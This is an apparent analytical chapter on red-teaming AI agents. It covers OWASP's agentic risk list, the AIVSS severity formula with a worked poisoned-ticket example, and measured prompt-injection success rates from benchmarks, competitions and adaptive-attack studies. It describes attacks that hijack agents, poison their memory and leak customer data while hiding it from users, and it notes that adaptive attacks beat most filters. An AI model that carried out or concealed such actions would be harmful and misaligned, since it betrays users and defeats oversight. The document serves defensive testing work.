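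## OWASP's agentic risk list and severity score

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community that publishes free guidance on software security, offers a list of ten risks that red teams can use to name the weaknesses they find in an agent. It also offers a severity score to help them decide which weaknesses to fix first. OWASP's generative AI project has more than 25,000 members, according to OWASP (2026), and security companies such as F5 help fund it.

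### The ten entries

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. The table lists each entry with any incident that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario name as an example in the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Hidden instructions redirect the agent | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Amazon Q |
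| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Leaked credentials let the agent act beyond its intended scope | None |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker poisons a component that the agent loads while running | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Planted information changes the agent's behaviour long afterwards | Gemini memory attack |
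| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Spoofed messages misdirect other agents | None |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | A false signal spreads through automated steps and does more damage at each | None |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action | None |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it does or acts on its own initiative | Replit |

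The evidence for the list has grown since then. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports that OWASP's latest review of the field links published vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breach reports to nearly every category of agentic risk. In one case, the publisher of an MCP server called postmark-mcp released 15 clean versions before adding a line of code that sent users' data away. AMTSO's third attack vector describes this pattern.

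OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for applications built on LLMs, whether or not they are agents. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection leads the 2026 edition of that list. The agentic list has no entry called prompt injection, because it is a technique that can cause several of the listed risks. According to Help Net Security, OWASP maps prompt injection to six of the ten agentic risks.

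### How OWASP chose and ordered the risks

OWASP's volunteers released an early public draft, received thousands of comments and revised the list with a review board that included people from NIST, Microsoft, Cisco and the Alan Turing Institute. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report hundreds of contributors, while OWASP (2025) mentions more than 100 experts. Neither account describes a formula or vote that determined the order of the risks.

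*AIVSS Scoring System For OWASP Agentic AI Core Security Risks v0.8* (2026), which defines OWASP's severity score, has its own ten categories. OWASP describes the Top 10 as largely based on these categories and therefore warns readers not to treat it as independent validation of them.

The two lists rank risks differently. Agent goal hijack comes first in the Top 10, but the closest category in the AIVSS document, agent goal and instruction manipulation, comes last in a list that is supposed to run from most to least severe. In a December 2025 survey, contributors to the AIVSS project ranked that same category near the top, just behind access control violations. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, although the document lists them third. A tester with time for only three categories would choose different ones depending on which OWASP ranking they followed.

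### Why a list of risks is not a test procedure

A laboratory could use the list to check that it has not forgotten a type of risk. From the entry on memory poisoning (ASI06), for example, it would know to test whether the support agent saves instructions from a poisoned ticket. To run that test, the laboratory would also need steps to follow, an expected result and a pass criterion, which the name of a risk does not supply. Two laboratories could therefore test the same agent for ASI06 and reach opposite conclusions.

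The entries also overlap, like AMTSO's vectors and the red teaming guide's categories. A vendor could run only the poisoned ticket attack and claim to have tested three of the ten entries: goal hijack, tool misuse and, if the agent saves the instructions, memory poisoning.

Translating results from one OWASP list to the other makes the counts even less reliable. OWASP maps two Top 10 entries, tool misuse and unexpected code execution, primarily to one AIVSS category, and maps privilege abuse and rogue agents primarily to another. The same findings could therefore count as four categories in the Top 10 but only two in AIVSS. Two AIVSS categories, untraceability and unsafe interaction with critical systems, are not the primary match for any Top 10 entry.

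Other OWASP documents deal more directly with testing. Its AI Testing Guide and the joint red teaming guide from the previous section are the natural places to look for procedures. In March 2026, OWASP (2026) announced a taxonomy of red teaming for agents and a set of criteria for choosing a red teaming vendor. The taxonomy covers attacks, checks on defences and feedback across a system's lifecycle. OWASP's *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026), a guide for people who build and defend agents, covers assurance testing. OWASP's announcements of the taxonomy, the vendor criteria and the builders' guide do not mention expected results or pass criteria for the ten entries. Before basing a repeatable test for an entry on any of these documents, a laboratory would need to check that the document supplies steps, an expected result and a pass criterion for that entry.

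### The AI Vulnerability Scoring System

AMTSO leaves each tester to define "high" and "critical" severity. A shared score could fill that gap, and OWASP has proposed one called the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP Introduces AI Vulnerability Scoring System for Emerging Threats* (2025) describes the draft OWASP presented at a conference that year. At the time, OWASP expected to finish version 1.0 in 2026. Version 0.8 appears to be the latest. Huang (2026) announced it in *Agentic AI* on 19 March. Huang is one of its five lead authors and also led the joint red teaming guide. OWASP published version 0.8 with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, after more than 1,000 public comments on version 0.5.

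AIVSS starts from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10. The base score in CVSS version 4.0 combines 11 ratings. Five describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, whether it needs special conditions, which privileges the attacker needs and whether a user has to take part. The other six describe the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, once for the vulnerable system and once for any systems beyond it. OWASP does not allow scores from version 3.1 because that version rates harm to other systems differently.

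AIVSS is based on the idea that an agent can make a flaw more dangerous. OWASP gives the example of an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, which it considers serious in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email the data to a competitor. AIVSS therefore uses the CVSS score as a minimum and adds to it based on what the agent can do.

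The uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), fills part of the gap between the base score and 10:

$$\text{AARS}=(10-\text{CVSS\_Base})\times\frac{\text{Factor\_Sum}}{10}\times\text{ThM}$$

$$\text{AIVSS}=(\text{CVSS\_Base}+\text{AARS})\times\text{Mitigation\_Factor}$$

Factor_Sum is the total of ten ratings of the agent, each 0.0, 0.5 or 1.0. ThM, the threat multiplier, is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP sets the default at 0.97, close to the maximum, because many attacks on agents are plain text, which attackers can reuse without much technical work.

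The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Assessors use 1.00 unless they can show that the defences work. They round the result to one decimal place and assign it to a band: low (0.1–3.9), medium (4.0–6.9), high (7.0–8.9) or critical (9.0–10.0).

### Scoring the poisoned ticket

This example assumes that an assessor has given the poisoned ticket attack a CVSS base score of 7.0. The assessor then rates the support agent on the ten factors. The table summarises OWASP's rubric and adds a plausible rating for the agent.

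| Factor | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Support agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in non-critical or sandboxed work | Acts alone in production or critical systems | 1.0 |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Can read and write within tight limits | Broad tools with high authority | 0.5 |
| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural language for questions, not actions | Natural language drives planning and tool use | 1.0 |
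| Context | None | Narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Limited variation with strict guardrails | High variation with weak guardrails | 1.0 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Little visibility into why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory within a session | Long-term memory | 1.0 |
| Identity | Fixed | Limited changes, such as for one tool | Can take on roles or cross between customers' systems | 0.0 |
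| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Complex coordination | 0.5 |
| Self-modification | None | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change tools or control flow, or write and run code | 0.0 |

The ratings add up to 6.5. The company has no effective defence, and the red team has a working ticket, so the mitigation factor is 1.00 and the threat multiplier is 0.97. The calculation has four steps:

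1. The gap is 10 − 7.0 = 3.0.
2. The uplift is 3.0 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 1.8915.
3. The score before rounding is (7.0 + 1.8915) × 1.00 = 8.8915.
4. The final score is 8.9, at the top of the high band.

The rating for tools is debatable. The support agent can email any address, so its tools are not tightly limited, but it does not control cloud servers or industrial machinery. If a second assessor rates its tools 1.0 instead of 0.5, the sum rises to 7.0, the uplift to 2.037 and the score to 9.0, which is critical. The table shows the effects of this and some other single changes to the original assessment.

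| Change | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | High |
| Tools rated 1.0 | 9.0 | Critical |
| Base score of 8.0 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Flaw only theoretical | 8.0 | High |
| Partial mitigation | 7.4 | High |
| Strong mitigation | 6.0 | Medium |

Changing one factor by one step moves this score by only about 0.15, which changes the band because the score was already close to the boundary. The same step has a larger effect when the base score is low, moving the score by about 0.38 points for a base score of 2.1 but only 0.03 for a base score of 9.4.

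If the assessor judges the mitigation to be strong rather than partial, the score falls by 1.4 points, about ten times the effect of the change in the tools rating. A flaw with strong mitigation cannot score above 6.7, even if criminals are already exploiting it. With partial mitigation the maximum is 8.3, which is still too low for the flaw to be rated critical.

OWASP defines strong mitigation as defences that the organisation has validated and can enforce consistently under real conditions. The score therefore depends on a security test, but the definition sets no minimum result for that test. If a product blocks 95% of poisoned tickets, one assessor could call the mitigation strong and another could call it partial because one ticket in 20 still works. OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that its contributors agreed on, and plans to adjust it when organisations report how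 well their defences work.

The formula also does not include the attack's success rate. The AIVSS document argues that assessors should consider the probability that an attack works, because agents vary from run to run. But the only factor that reflects this variation is non-determinism, and it can give a less reliable attack a higher score. If the support agent leaks records every time it reads the ticket, an assessor could rate its non-determinism 0.0, for a score of 8.6. If it leaks them only one time in ten, the rating could be 1.0 and the score 8.9. An assessor could offset the increase by rating the unreliable attack as more complex in CVSS, but the document does not link a measured success rate to either the non-determinism or the complexity rating.

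### What the numbers can support

OWASP cautions that AIVSS scores are ordinal. They rank flaws, but going from 5.0 to 6.0 is not the same increase in risk as going from 9.0 to 10.0. Users should therefore never average scores, and should treat two flaws in the same band, such as a 9.4 and a 9.7, as equally urgent.

The caveat about the final scores also applies to the ten factor ratings. An appendix describes their scale as ordinal, yet the formula adds them up as if every step were the same size. Giving an agent long-term memory instead of session memory adds as much to the total as letting it act alone in production instead of only in a sandbox. OWASP offers no evidence that these changes are equally dangerous. Scores with different weights would be just as easy to calculate and could rank the same flaws in a different order.

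OWASP still considers a difference meaningful if it crosses a boundary, as between 6.8 and 7.2. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that small disagreements can move a score. In the running example, two people scored the same attack on the same agent 8.9 and 9.0 only because they read one row of the rubric differently.

The bands also separate flaws less well than CVSS's bands do. OWASP scores one example for each of its ten categories, all with a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no mitigation.

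| Example | CVSS base | Factor sum | AIVSS | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | Critical |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | Critical |
| Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | Critical |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | Critical |
| Memory and context manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | High |
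| Unsafe interaction with critical systems | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | Critical |
| Supply chain and dependency risk | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | Critical |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | High |
| Goal and instruction manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | High |

Under CVSS, three of the ten are critical, three high, three medium and one low. Under AIVSS, seven are critical and three high. A company that followed OWASP's advice to treat flaws in the same severity band alike would have no guidance on which of the seven critical ones to fix first. The AIVSS project is working on a decision-tree method, based on the existing Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, that could help with that choice.

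The formula causes this crowding. With no mitigation and the support agent's factor sum of 6.5, a trivial flaw with a base score of 0.1 would get 6.3. Every flaw in that agent would fall between 6.3 and 10, as long as a demonstration existed and the assessor kept the same ratings. OWASP considers the large increase for minor flaws useful information. In its goal manipulation example, most of the 7.1 comes from the agent's design, so OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory before spending much effort on the flaw itself. This advice is sensible for a company deciding how to build an agent, but less helpful to one that has already chosen its agent and wants to know which of 20 flaws to fix first.

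### Would two assessors agree?

The AIVSS document does not report any trial in which two assessors scored the same flaw independently. OWASP says that keeping records of past assessments improves consistency between teams, but gives no figures. It provides a standard file format for reports, which requires the CVSS ratings and all ten factor ratings. A second assessor could use such a report to check the arithmetic and see which ratings they disagree with. However, the format makes the system's version optional and has no dedicated field for the reasons behind each rating.

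The contributor survey asked people to rank the ten categories, not to score a flaw, so it doesn't test whether people agree on scores. OWASP reports that the average rankings were close together, with a spread of at most 31% of the possible range, and takes this as support for treating the risks as interdependent. But close averages can hide sharp disagreement. If half of the contributors ranked tool misuse first and half ranked it last, its average rank would be in the middle.

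OWASP's worked examples suggest that assessors will disagree about at least three things. The first is whether the factors describe the agent or the attack. On the scoring scale, a rating depends on whether the agent has a characteristic, but several examples rate only what matters to the particular attack. The supply chain example rates natural language 0.0 because the attack happens in code, even if the agent plans its work in natural language. An assessor who rated the poisoned ticket this way might give persistence and multi-agent interaction 0.0, since the leak needs neither, and the score would fall from 8.9 to 8.5.

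The rubric is also open to interpretation. To get 1.0 for self-modification, an agent must be able to alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code. The agent in the tool misuse example has tools that generate and execute code, but it gets 0.5. The agent in the memory example gets 1.0 because it draws on a poisoned document store, and the assistant in the goal manipulation example gets 1.0 because its goal shifts during a conversation. If an assessor gave that assistant 0.5 instead, the flaw's score would fall from 7.1 to 6.7 and its severity from high to medium.

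The CVSS base score is a third source of disagreement. It depends partly on whether a person other than the attacker has to take part in the attack. OWASP rates this as yes in its goal manipulation example because the attacker has to hold a conversation with the agent, but that doesn't require another person. In the poisoned ticket attack, an employee asks for a summary without knowing about the ticket, and assessors would have to decide how to rate that. They would also have to decide whether the customer database is part of the vulnerable system or a separate one. OWASP tells them to include every system the agent can reach through its tools when they rate the harm to other systems. The factors for tools and multi-agent interaction then raise the score again for much the same reason.

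OWASP could fairly easily test whether assessors agree by giving ten of them the same 20 flaws and evidence, then counting how often they chose the same severity band. Until someone does this, a company can use AIVSS to structure discussion among its own staff, but cannot safely assume that a flaw one red team scores at 8.9 is less serious than a flaw another team scores at 9.2.

Simpler rules may be easier to apply consistently. Help Net Security describes one from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two", which builds on an idea of Simon Willison's. Under this rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things without human approval: access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The support agent does all three, and two assessors would probably agree on that quickly. The rule cannot rank 20 flaws, but it identifies the combination that makes the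 poisoned ticket dangerous.

### The maturity framework rates organisations

In June 2026, OWASP released a framework that rates how well an organisation governs its agents. Poireault (2026), in *OWASP Introduces Agentic AI Security Maturity Framework*, explains that it compares two scales. The first has six levels for the kind of AI in use, from tools that staff have adopted without permission to agents that the organisation built itself. The second has four levels of governance:

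- level 0, where the organisation does not recognise that agents bring new risks;
- level 1, where it runs pilot projects under generic AI policies, with occasional red teaming;
- level 2, where it has formal policies, a named owner and human approval for decisions with a high impact;
- level 3, where it monitors agents continuously and can pause them.

An organisation finds its position on both scales and looks up the combination in a table. Green means its governance matches its agents, yellow means its security team may not see everything the agents do, and red means it has deployed agents without adequate governance. An organisation in a red cell can improve its controls or reduce the agent's permissions until the existing controls are sufficient.

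The framework's governance rating describes what an organisation does with its agents. It does not measure the maturity of testing guidance, which depends on how much of a test the guidance specifies. A company could reach level 3 with live dashboards and an emergency stop for its support agent, and still rely on a red team report that nobody else could reproduce. A laboratory could also run a carefully documented test on an agent whose owner is at level 0.

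## What measured attacks on agents show about repeating a test

Experiments since January 2025 have measured how much a test result changes when the tester varies the attacks, the number of attempts, the attacker's skill or the way of judging success. The result often changes by more than the differences between models or products that the test is meant to measure.

### The NIST hijacking study

An early example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published on 17 January 2025 by CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute. The institute's staff tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, Slack and banking tools and counts an attack as successful if the agent completes the malicious task planted in what it reads.

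The strongest of the benchmark's baseline attacks succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model on a random selection of the office tasks. The new attacks succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks set aside for measurement. The model, the tools and the definition of success stayed the same, so the new attacks account for the difference. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking settings.

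Newer models resist such attacks much better, so the 81% is weak evidence about current agents. The gap between 11% and 81% still matters for testing methods, because a tester who reported 11% would have badly underestimated the risk despite using the benchmark correctly.

A second tester can repeat only part of the study. They can rerun the baseline attacks with NIST's public code, *AgentDojo-Inspect*. CAISI's staff had repaired several faulty scenarios, so a tester who used the original AgentDojo might get a baseline other than 11%. A tester can't check the 81%, because CAISI's account does not include the wording of the new attacks.

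CAISI also looked at five malicious tasks separately. The attacks told the agent to send a harmless email to a stranger, run a malicious script, pass on a login code, send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, or steal and delete the user's largest files and demand a ransom. They succeeded 57% of the time on average, but much more often for some tasks and much less often for others. The malicious script combined a high success rate with serious harm. CAISI therefore advises testers to examine the success rate for each task as well as the average.

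An average also depends on which tasks the tester includes. If the five rates were 90%, 85%, 60%, 40% and 10% (invented figures), the average would be 57%. A second tester who left out the hardest task would report 69% for the same agent.

### Repeated attempts

When CAISI tried each of these attacks 25 times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. An attacker who can open a new support ticket every day can repeat an attack like this with little extra effort.

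If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{25}\approx 72\%.$$

The same reasoning limits what a tester can conclude from failed attacks. Ten runs without a leak are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, using a one-sided 95% confidence limit:

$$1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 26\%.$$

The 0.05 here comes from the 95% limit and is not a success rate. The tester needs 59 runs without a leak to bring the limit down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. AMTSO's draft leaves the number of repetitions to the tester, who could decide what success rate would be too high and calculate the number from that.

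Both calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. Suppose a tester has 100 poisoned tickets, of which 5 always work and 95 never do. The average success rate is 5%, so the calculation would predict that 72 tickets work at least once in 25 attempts each, but only 5 do. Results for real agents usually fall between these extremes. The assumption can also fail in the attacker's favour, because a person who reads the agent's replies can improve the next ticket, and an agent with memory may carry information over from the last one.

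Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks, provide data for checking the assumption. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the Opus 5 card, which also covers Opus 4.8. The table compares the reported rates with the rates expected if attempts were independent.

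| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

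The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the models. In every row the reported rate is lower than the formula predicts, probably because nearly every attempt fails in some scenarios. The formula's error is small for 10 attempts and large for 100, so a tester who wants to know what a persistent attacker could do has to run the attempts.

Reports also have to define what counts as an attempt. CAISI repeated the same attack 25 times. The AI security company Gray Swan, which runs the benchmark behind the Opus 5 figures, has since launched a public tracker of model risks that gives the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks on an agent succeeds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Fifteen different attacks test more weaknesses than one attack repeated 15 times, so the two procedures could give different results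 for the same agent. Rates in the tracker run from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. No plausible change in the definition of an attempt would close a gap that wide, but a different definition could easily change the order of the leading models.

Sample size matters most for these leaders. The Opus 5 comparison used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). If each attack ran once, a rate of 0.2% would mean about two successes, and Opus 4.8's rate of 0.5% would mean about six. Chance could explain that difference. It is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between Opus 5 (2.0%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%) within 15 attempts.

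The same model can also look safe or unsafe depending on where it runs. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts to attack Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. In the graphical interface, the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one trial, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

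Few developers publish enough to allow such checks. In a spring 2026 comparison, VentureBeat found that Anthropic showed how the success rate of attacks rose with the number of attempts, while OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score based on known attacks. Google had published no prompt injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models.

### Attackers who adapt

Fixed attacks can make a defence look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers chose and tuned an attack for each defence, and their success rate was above 90% for most of the 12.

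Two of the defences use prompts to remind the model which text to trust. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones.

The researchers also tested four filters that flag malicious text, the kind of product that AMTSO's guidelines cover. Three of them, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The automated attacker had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score, which many real attackers would not. The results show how the filters perform against a well-informed opponent. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

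The attacker's knowledge of a defence can by itself change a test's result. One defence runs the agent a second time with a hidden dummy request and compares the tool calls from the two runs. An automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about this defence and 95% when it had full knowledge of it. Two laboratories could therefore both truthfully describe their attacker as adaptive, yet one could report 76% and the other 95%.

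Specifying whether the attackers are human or automated is also not enough to make a test repeatable. On a selection of scenarios in 2025, human red teamers collectively beat the defence every time, while an automated search beat it 69% of the time. Nasr and colleagues concluded that testers could not yet rely on automation alone. By July 2026, automation had outperformed humans in at least one test. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to attack other models, which succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while human testers had succeeded in only a small share of the same scenarios.

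OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so nobody else can repeat tests that use it. OpenAI also trains its models on GPT-Red's attacks, which makes GPT-Red a poor test of those models. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, yet Gray Swan's indirect attacks succeeded against the same model 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The number of attempts explains only part of the difference. The chance of at least one success in 15 attempts can't be more than 15 times the average success rate per attempt, so Gray Swan's attacks must have averaged at least 1.3% per attempt, over 25 times OpenAI's figure. The rest of the difference could come from the type of attack, the training on GPT-Red's attacks or the attackers' skill.

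Even the length of a conversation can reverse the security ranking of two models. Cisco tested 15 models, not complete agents, with 30,090 single messages and 1,456 longer conversations in which the attacker could respond to refusals. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 2.7% of the single messages and 24.7% of the conversations, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high attack success rate for single messages but the lowest of all for conversations, at about 8%, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

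The conversations averaged about 97 per model, so the margin of error could be as much as 10 percentage points either way. In the same study, switching on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut its rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%, a drop too large for that margin to explain.

Guidance can't standardise an attacker's skill, but it can require a report to state the attacker's knowledge, number of attempts and computing budget, and what feedback the attacker received from the defence. A laboratory could also publish the same attacker's results against an undefended agent, which would give a second tester a baseline for calibration.

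### What a competition counts as success

Public competitions collect attacks from many people with different skills. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an early contest on Gray Swan's platform. The contest offered prize money and fed participants' attacks into benchmarks and live rankings. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later one, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. The organisers worked with several AI developers and with government institutes from the United States and the United Kingdom.

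Participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 3.2% of attempts, or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the rate from attempts. If a second contest used submissions instead, its rate could be four times as high without any change in the agents.

The choice of measure also affects how different two models appear. After the competition, the organisers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against every model, leaving out scenarios with images for models that can't process images. The table shows the models that did best and worst in the competition itself.

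| Measure | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 13 of 37 (35%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Success of the 2,679 selected attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

Gemini was 17 times as vulnerable when measured by attempts, but only about three times when measured by scenarios. It was no longer the most vulnerable model when the organisers reran the selected attacks, because those attacks succeeded more than half the time against two others.

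To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user. Gemini carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those its final reply also passed the concealment check, which gives the 8.5% attack success rate. Only 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check, so without the concealment requirement the attack success rate would have been about 2% instead of 0.5%. The higher rate would probably matter more to a company whose customer records had leaked.

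Many successful attacks failed when the organisers tried them again on the same model. Even for the Claude and GPT families, where attacks repeated comparatively well, Dziemian and colleagues report only that at least half worked a second time. Each attack got one run per model, which they acknowledge can give unreliable results. AMTSO's validity rule has the same problem, because an attack can count as valid after a single successful run.

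The rates do not measure everyday risk. Participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, and the organisers asked developers to switch off extra safeguards. A few skilled people also strongly influenced the results. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* nevertheless recommends competitions as a way to find attacks that fixed benchmarks miss.

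Another laboratory can download the competition's test environment, but not the full set of attacks. The organisers published 95 attacks that had worked on an open model from Alibaba and on none of the closed models, and they offer to run the full benchmark on request. This protects users, but the public set is a poor sample, and a laboratory that relied on it would make every leading model look safe. Attacks that worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none of the selected attacks that had worked on the Alibaba model worked on Opus.

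### Whether several teams get the same result

The most direct evidence on whether different teams get the same results comes from a test of a model on ordinary questions, not from a test of agents. In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave the model Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school mathematics problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that the scores differed, with Singapore initially getting 89.9% and the United States 96.4%.

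The teams shared their code and logs and found that their scores differed because they had extracted answers from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on its length. After they corrected this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, and all three scores were within 1.6 points of each other. The teams were experts, met every week and used a public benchmark with clear right answers. Results from two laboratories that share only a written method for testing agents would probably differ by more.

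Members of the same network ran a larger exercise on agents in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. One tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, including when a file or web page contained planted instructions. The other tested whether agents could solve hacking puzzles, which measures skill rather than resistance to attack.

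The exercise does not show how closely several teams' results would agree. In the leakage and fraud tests, Singapore ran the agents for the main comparison, and the other countries mostly assessed the results in their own languages. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English assessments, but the main report gives no rate of agreement. One model's English pass rate is 57.1% in Canada's chapter and 60% in France's. Neither chapter explains the difference, which is about five verdicts across 156 tasks.

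In the hacking part, the British, Australian and European Union teams first ran the same baseline to make sure their setups matched. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the EU office's role. The main report does not compare the three teams' baseline scores, which would have been the exercise's most useful evidence on reproducibility.

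The hacking tests show how much one agent's results vary between attempts. Each agent tried every puzzle ten times. In a set of 79 puzzles, one model passed 39 (49%) on some attempts and failed them on others, and the other model did the same on 45 (57%). For about half the set, the result of a single run would have depended on chance.

The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may therefore be enough to compare averages over many tasks, but not to measure the success rate of a single attack that rarely works.

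Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect on the success rate, and doubling the limit on the text the agent could process produced almost no extra successes. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, lowered one model's score and left the other's unchanged. The report is inconsistent about which model was affected, with one answer in its results section and another in its closing summary, so a second tester would have to consult the data.

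Faulty environments also affected the results. One puzzle referred to a file that did not exist, which directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. A search of the logs found signs of technical trouble in 13% of one model's failed runs and 40% of the other's. Such faults can make an agent look safe in a security test. Canadian assessors suspected that planted instructions worked less often in Farsi partly because the agents were worse at carrying them out. Requiring a harmless control task in the same environment, as AMTSO's draft does, would catch some of these cases.

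### How judges' mistakes change a rate

In the leakage and fraud tests, Seah and colleagues compared the verdicts of two AI judges with those of human assessors. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of tasks and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient. For example, some passed an agent that had started a harmful task and then paused to ask a question.

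The rate of disagreement varied by type of task. In Farsi, the better judge differed from the humans in 4% of tasks with planted instructions and in 43.5% of tasks with no attack, where the agent just had to handle information sensibly. A single overall error rate for a judge would hide this difference. The human verdicts are also an imperfect standard, because assessors sometimes disagreed about the same run.

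Even a fairly good judge can distort a measurement when attacks rarely work. Suppose an agent leaks records in 20 of 1,000 runs, a true rate of 2%. If the judge catches 90% of the leaks and wrongly flags 5% of the safe runs, it will report 18 real leaks and 49 false ones, a rate of 6.7%. If a security product then halves the number of leaks, the reported rate falls only to 5.9%, which makes the product look far less effective than it is.

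A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{reported rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate}-\text{false alarm rate}}=\frac{6.7\%-5\%}{90\%-5\%}=2\%.$$

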